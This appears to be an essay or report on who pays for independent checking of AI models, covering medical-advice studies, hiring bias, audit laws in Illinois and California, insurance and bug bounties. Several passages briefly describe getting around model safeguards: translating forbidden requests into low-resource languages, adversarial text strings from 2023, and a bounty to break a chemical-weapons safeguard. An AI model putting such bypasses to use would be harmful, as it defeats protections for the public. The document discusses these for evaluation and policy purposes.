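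Safety training also carries over poorly from English. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that such training cut harmful output by about 45 per cent in languages with plenty of training text, but by only 20 per cent in languages with little. It also notes that nobody had published a systematic safety evaluation for Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the activity inside models that accompanies a refusal. For harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, this signal was usually less than a tenth as strong as in English, though that doesn't show how often the models would have complied.

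An English speaker can get around a model's safeguards by translating a forbidden request into a language where they are weaker. Developers and governments therefore have a much larger stake in whether a model refuses a request in Hausa for help with an attack than in whether it gets a Hausa speaker's arithmetic right.

### Everyday questions

People who ask a chatbot about a headache rarely learn whether they got the best advice, and few lose enough from bad advice to pay for a test. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine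 or a trusted website.

When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56 per cent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45 per cent. The control group did better than these users at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing care.

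Part of the problem was that people left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the information the model needed. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The usual tests would have missed all this. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it gave the right answer. Testing with a second AI as the patient didn't help much either, because the simulated patients did better than real ones and failed on different problems.

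Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total. The doctors' and researchers' time would have cost much more, but any large developer could have afforded the study. Developers may have had little reason to run it, since exam scores are easier to advertise.

The participants were acting out someone else's illness and used models from 2024. Results also depend on the question. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes one study in which expert and lay judges both accepted only 31 per cent of 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete descriptions of symptoms. In another study it describes, six chatbots averaged 80 per cent on chronic cough.

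In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health and travel. The tools' overall scores, which covered accuracy and qualities such as clarity, ranged from 55 to 71 per cent. One question about savings deliberately overstated the annual tax-free allowance by £5,000, and two of the tools didn't correct the error. Which? pays for its work largely from members' subscriptions.

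### People scored by someone else's system

A job applicant can't test the software that rejects her. Four researchers at the University of Hong Kong (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had AI models score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Among similarly qualified candidates, the models scored women higher and Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

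If an AI hiring tool reduced one group's chance of an interview from 10 to 8 per cent, no single applicant could detect the difference. Someone would need about 3,200 similar applicants from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing it. An employer with that many applicants could make the comparison, but the result might be unwelcome, because evidence of discrimination could help applicants sue.

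Applicants may have a larger stake when many employers buy the same software. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications that he says went through its system. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him notify other applicants aged 40 or over so they could join his age discrimination claim. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

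The worst measured error rate comes from an older, simpler system that Michigan used between 2013 and 2015 to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided without human involvement, and found no fraud in 93 per cent of them. Michigan had been charging penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, so it collected money from the software's mistakes. It reviewed the cases only after people had begun to challenge the accusations in court.

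### Repairs follow complaints

Checking by large customers can also make a model worse for everyone else if the developer has limited time for repairs. Suppose it can make ten repairs per version, and all ten used to address common complaints from small users. The bank then reports eight defects and threatens to leave. If the developer fixes all eight and none of them affects the small users, they get two repairs instead of ten. The bank's fees might pay for more engineers, in which case the small users need not lose anything.

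The earlier table of savings from the bank's tests is based on the assumption that repairs never compete with one another. If they do, a large customer's checking can leave others worse off.

There is good evidence that developers fix the problems that outsiders measure. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a few months later for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies that the first study had not named.

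| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved, while the two unnamed ones still made about as many mistakes as the named ones had at first. The companies might have differed for other reasons, but the timing suggests that publicity mattered. The women in the photographs had no contract with any of these companies, so publicity can also protect people who aren't customers. Nobody knows whether the companies also fixed problems that the test didn't cover.

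### Checkers without a large stake

Olson's theory predicts little of the work described in this section, because the researchers who tested models on medical advice or African languages will save almost nothing themselves if the models improve.

People without a large stake sometimes check claims partly because they get something else from doing so. Academics need publications, and Which? attracts subscribers with its product tests, much as the American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journals. But this doesn't easily explain why sixteen volunteers scored hundreds of reports for Reuel and colleagues. They may have valued the credit, but they could have earned it through less tedious work.

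A little altruism may be enough to motivate someone to check a claim when the finding helps many people. Suppose a volunteer's work costs her 2,000 dollars in time and saves strangers 3 million dollars. If she values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of a cent, the work is worth 3,000 dollars to her. She would still prefer that somebody else do it, so the volunteer's dilemma remains, but far more people would find the work worthwhile than if everyone were purely self-interested.

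Altruism of this kind and professional credit both lead checkers to the most widely used models. Reuel and colleagues found 242 outside evaluations of Google's models, about 16 per release, but only one evaluation of the single model in their data from G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi. Small groups of users therefore depend on people who care about them specifically, as many of Masakhane's researchers do.

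Journalists can choose what to check for reasons other than a large stake in the result. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, which relies mainly on donations, analysed risk scores that courts in a Florida county had used for people accused of crimes. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the software had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The seller replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both findings can be true when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Defendants could not have learned either from their own scores.

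Public research councils and foundations pay for much of the academic work. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge funders including British, German and Danish public bodies, and one co-author also receives money from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Researchers who depend on developers' money may hesitate to study subjects that would embarrass those companies, though such funding doesn't prove that developers influence the results.

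Outside checkers also tend to be late. Bean and colleagues tested three models, finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. That same month, OpenAI removed one of the three, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. A researcher who repeated the study on newer models would get less credit than the original researchers did.

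## Can the checking of a few be made to serve everyone?

Governments, developers and researchers have proposed many ways to spread the benefits of checking. Each changes at least one of four things: how much of the gain the checker keeps, what a check costs, whether the checker must share the results, and who pays to test uses that nobody with a large stake cares about.

In the earlier example, each batch of tests costs 100,000 dollars and the bank buys three. Suppose the developer fixes every defect it hears about, for all users.

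| Remedy | Batches of tests | Small users' savings (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the bank keeps its findings to itself | 3 | 0 |
| The bank must share its findings | 3 | 5,250,000 |
| The bank must share, and tests cost half as much | 4 | 5,625,000 |
| The bank must share, and a public body buys the batches the bank won't | 6 | 5,906,250 |

Here a duty to share findings helps the small users far more than extra testing does, because the first batches find the most common defects. But the bank's findings are of little use to small users whose work differs from the bank's, and only a body that tests their own uses can help them.

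### New laws in Illinois and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Auditors who want the state's approval | Anyone who sells audits of AI controls needed to comply with state law |
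| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| What the public can read | A summary and a redacted copy of each audit report | The state's criteria for approving auditors | Information about registered auditors |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including passages the developer has redacted from its published documents. The developer may forbid them to take notes or copies and may require them to read the material on its premises. It has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the audit report and must say what kind of information it removed and why. State officials can ask for the report, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

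The audit covers whether the developer has followed the Act and its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It doesn't cover a developer's claim about a bar exam. The Act also bans false statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the developer's safety plan. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, similarly contrasts an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word with an independent "crash test" of the product. The article is from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed auditors.

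Some of the Act's disclosure rules could help ordinary users. A developer that releases a model has to list the languages it supports and its intended uses. Large developers also have to summarise their risk assessments in a format that computers can read, which makes it easier for outsiders to compare them. However, a developer can list Hausa as a supported language without reporting how often the model gets Hausa questions wrong.

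Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer could save money by skipping the first one, but not the second.

California's SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", or approved auditors. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the scheme voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm, a court must treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant, though not conclusive. In Olson's terms, this benefit is a selective incentive, since only developers that pay for an audit get it.

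SB 813 requires the approved auditors to report their methods to the state every year, but not their findings about any model. Other testers could still gain, because reusing a method takes less work than inventing one.

AB 1405 is meant to make auditors more trustworthy. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't audit their own work or seek a job with a client during an audit. Their reports must also state what they didn't assess and where they lacked access. A buyer deciding how far to trust an AI would want to know this, but only the audited company receives the report.

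Illinois's audit requirements and California's deadlines are more than a year away, so there are no results to judge these laws by.

### Who should hire the auditor?

The Illinois law lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark first proposed a more ambitious system of this kind in 2019 and defend it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is at Anthropic, one of the companies that might have to buy such services.

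Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures struggle to turn their goals into technical rules quickly enough, and that the industry bodies that write technical standards have no democratic authority to settle questions such as what counts as unfair bias. They therefore want governments to set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions approved by banks' AI. Governments would license private regulators and audit them against those outcomes, and companies would have to hire one. Competition would give the private regulators a reason to invest in better methods, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions.

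Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that private experts could do better than officials. But Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that competition for developers' business will make auditors lenient, as it did the credit-rating agencies that lost their reputations after the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose a certificate is worth 10 million dollars to a developer. A strict auditor would have a 60 per cent chance of passing the developer, and a lenient one a 95 per cent chance. The developer would pay the lenient auditor up to 3.5 million dollars more. The Illinois and California laws forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor next year.

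The licence is Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard. If an auditor's licence is worth 20 million dollars in future profits, leniency is unprofitable once it carries more than a 17.5 per cent chance of losing the licence. Weil doubts that governments could detect leniency that reliably. Officials would need enough expertise to check the auditors' work, and if they had it, there would be less reason to use private auditors.

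Both could be right, but about different outcomes. An official can sample a bank's transactions and count the frauds without understanding how the AI works. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of check. Suppose strict regulators keep each developer's chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and lenient ones let it rise to 1 in 100. A strict regulator that oversaw five developers for five years would have about a 98 per cent chance of a clean record, and a lenient one about a 78 per cent chance, so the government could learn almost nothing from a clean record about how strict its regulator had been.

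A state could also assign auditors by lot and pay them from a fee on all large developers. Illinois can already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its law. Assigning and paying auditors this way would remove their incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve methods.

Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would then do the auditor's job, and would lose money if it misjudged the risk. The government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay out. An insurer could hire the same specialists an independent auditor would, and charge more when a developer's systems were hard to evaluate.

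Weil's opponents often point out that manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories for its tests. He replies that this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could injure, so they want an honest label. But a cyberattack by an AI may harm people who never bought anything from its developer. By the same reasoning, audits that developers pay for should work better for ordinary claims about accuracy, where the customer usually bears the loss. Customers often don't notice an AI's errors, though, so their demand for an honest certificate could be weak.

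There is also evidence that insurers don't always check the risks they cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed the means to verify customers' security. CSIS therefore proposes licensing independent verifiers so that insurance can work, while Weil wants insurers to supply the discipline that verifiers lack. The proposals are compatible if the insurer chooses the verifier.

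Mandatory insurance would raise the checker's share of the gain. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood, and so gains when one fire-resistant house protects the others. But an AI developer's liability insurer saves only the claims it would otherwise have paid. If 20,000 users each lose $300 and nobody sues, the insurer has no more reason than the developer to prevent the loss.

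Very large losses cause a similar problem. If a policy pays at most 500 million dollars and a catastrophe would do 100 billion dollars of damage, the insurer bears 0.5 per cent of the loss. Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect such risks, and would add public oversight and make insurers liable for false risk assessments. He also suggests copying an American law under which the operators of all licensed nuclear reactors can be charged after an accident at any one of them. If five developers shared the cost of a 1-billion-dollar accident equally, each would pay 200 million dollars for a rival's mistake that would otherwise cost it nothing. They would then have a reason to check one another, like the members of Olson's intermediate group.

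Politicians have so far preferred licensed auditors to compulsory insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Fathom's Andrew Freedman and Hadfield argued for it in Fortune (2026), comparing AI companies with public companies, which can't certify their own accounts. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five approved auditors. Weil reported in July that an earlier version of SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, had failed. The version that became law in September doesn't shield them, which removes one of his objections, but developers can still choose and pay their auditors.

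### Promises made in September 2026

Developers have also offered to let outsiders in without a law requiring it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could check claims with much less effort, because they wouldn't have to wait for a release or guess what happens inside a company. They could also examine internal systems that customers never see. Whether this helps users depends on what the evaluators may publish without the company's permission. The outside reports on the Hugging Face intrusion show that people with such access can tell the public a lot. But a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, which gives the evaluators a reason to be lenient even if their pay doesn't depend on their findings.

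On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

The accord might hold even without a court, because the six companies are few enough to form an intermediate group in Olson's sense. This works only if each company can see what the others are doing. If a company doesn't name its auditor and publish what the auditor found, neither its rivals nor its users can tell whether it has kept its promise.

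Customers could make such promises harder to break. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that large businesses might demand audits before buying AI models. A bank that made an audit a condition of a $2 million contract would give the developer a reason of its own to pay for one. If the developer published the audit report, every other user could read it.

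### Making tests cheaper and safer to run

Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that has helped address a practical obstacle to outside testing. Developers don't want testers to copy their models, and testers want to keep their questions secret from developers.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side revealing its secrets. The test used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator can't read. The hardware first proved which program the enclave was running, so both sides could approve it. The encrypted questions and the model then entered the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers from its run and grade them. The questions were unused ones from a safety test by the MLCommons consortium. Singapore's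 AI Safety Institute also ran an evaluation with its own private questions.

A bank could use the same method to test a model on confidential loan documents. But the trial used one of Google's smaller models, so it is weak evidence of what the method would cost on the largest ones. The method also doesn't give anyone a new reason to pay for a test.

Legal risk can add as much to the cost of a test as the work itself. In an earlier example, a volunteer would spend 2,000 dollars' worth of her time on a test because she valued its benefit to strangers at 3,000 dollars. A 1 per cent chance of a 200,000-dollar legal bill would raise her expected cost to 4,000 dollars, and she wouldn't run the test. A safe harbour, which legally protects testers who act in good faith, would remove the added cost without anyone having to pay her.

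In an open letter in March 2024, more than 350 researchers and others asked AI companies for a safe harbour for outside testers. American law offers only part of that protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also covers only security research, so it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for bias. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for AI researchers, partly because the researchers' main difficulty was the companies' control over their own platforms. A company can close a tester's account without going to court, so a useful safe harbour would have to prevent that too.

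The Illinois Act protects employees who report violations, but not outside testers. It also requires the state to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. These are mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a drug dose that an AI invents and a pharmacist catches wouldn't count. From 2029, the state will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Other developers could learn from it, but only long after an incident.

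Developers need to hear about shared flaws much sooner. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions found strings of text that defeated the safeguards of several open models, and many of the same strings worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. They contacted OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic directly before publishing, but smaller developers had to wait for the paper. In 2025 a group of researchers proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a central body to pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect, similar to arrangements that already exist in software security. These measures would spread findings that testers are willing to share, but wouldn't persuade a bank to report a defect that is hurting its competitors.

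Bounties pay people for finding flaws, which raises the finder's share of the gain. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new safeguard against questions about chemical weapons. About 340 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four who got through every level. Because most participants earned nothing, Anthropic paid about $15 per hour of testing.

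Whoever pays a bounty chooses what it covers. Anthropic paid people to try to defeat a safeguard whose failure would have embarrassed the company badly. Bounties can also cover harms to people who aren't customers. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in the software that cropped its users' photographs, and gave $3,500 to an entrant who showed that the software favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. But companies don't have to offer bounties for problems they would rather not hear about.

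### Paying for what nobody checks

Joint funds can pay for tests that no single party would buy. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than 10 million dollars for research on AI safety. AVERI also relies on pooled money. According to Fortune, its donors include charitable funders, current and former employees of AI companies, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. Fathom campaigns for licensed auditors, and the AI Underwriting Company sells insurance, so both may gain if audits become common.

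A compulsory fee would prevent the free riding that a voluntary fund allows. Suppose tests in 14 neglected languages cost 100,000 dollars each, and a state divided the bill equally among seven large developers. Each would pay 200,000 dollars, or 0.04 per cent of the 500 million dollars in revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. Illinois now charges its fee only to administer that law, so legislators would have to extend the fee to cover testing.

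Somebody would also have to choose which tests to fund. In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) offer a method for scientific papers. They expect AI to produce plausible papers faster than people can check them. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Researchers already check a great deal when they read, teach or build on a paper, but most of what they learn stays in private notes.

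Zong and Zhang propose a shared record of these checks, each linked to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper. Researchers could add to it with little extra work, like the lawyers in an earlier example who pooled the briefs they had checked anyway. They would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. The record would grade each check on an eight-step scale, so that many shallow endorsements couldn't outweigh one thorough audit. The lowest step would note that a paper is relevant, and the highest would record its successful use in later work. Researchers could cite checks as separate pieces of work, so someone who repeats an old study on a new model would get more credit.

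The system would direct researchers to the checks that matter most by giving each possible check a priority:

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) / expected cost

Fit is how well the task suits the checker. Independence is lower if she shares a laboratory, a model or code with the original researchers. Value depends on the consequences if the claim is true or false. Marginal gain is how much a check of that depth would add to what people already know.

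The same formula could rank tests of AI models. Suppose one test reruns the bar exam on a popular model, another checks the medical advice it gives in Hausa, and the two differ in only four of the formula's terms.

| Test | Uncertainty | Value | Neglectedness | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam in English | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Medical advice in Hausa | 0.8 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.08 |

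The Hausa test comes first by a wide margin, although it costs twice as much and has a lower value. But uncertainty, neglectedness and marginal gain all tend to be high when nobody has checked a claim, so the formula may count the same fact three times. Without the neglectedness term, the bar exam would rank above the Hausa test, with a score of 2 against 1.2.

Zong and Zhang intend the formula as a starting point, and want pilot projects to estimate each term and test whether the rankings lead to useful checks. They report no trial so far. A pilot could show which tests find the most errors for the money, but not how much a Hausa speaker's health should count against an English-speaking lawyer's time. If a state used the formula to spend a compulsory fee, its legislators would have to answer for that weighting.
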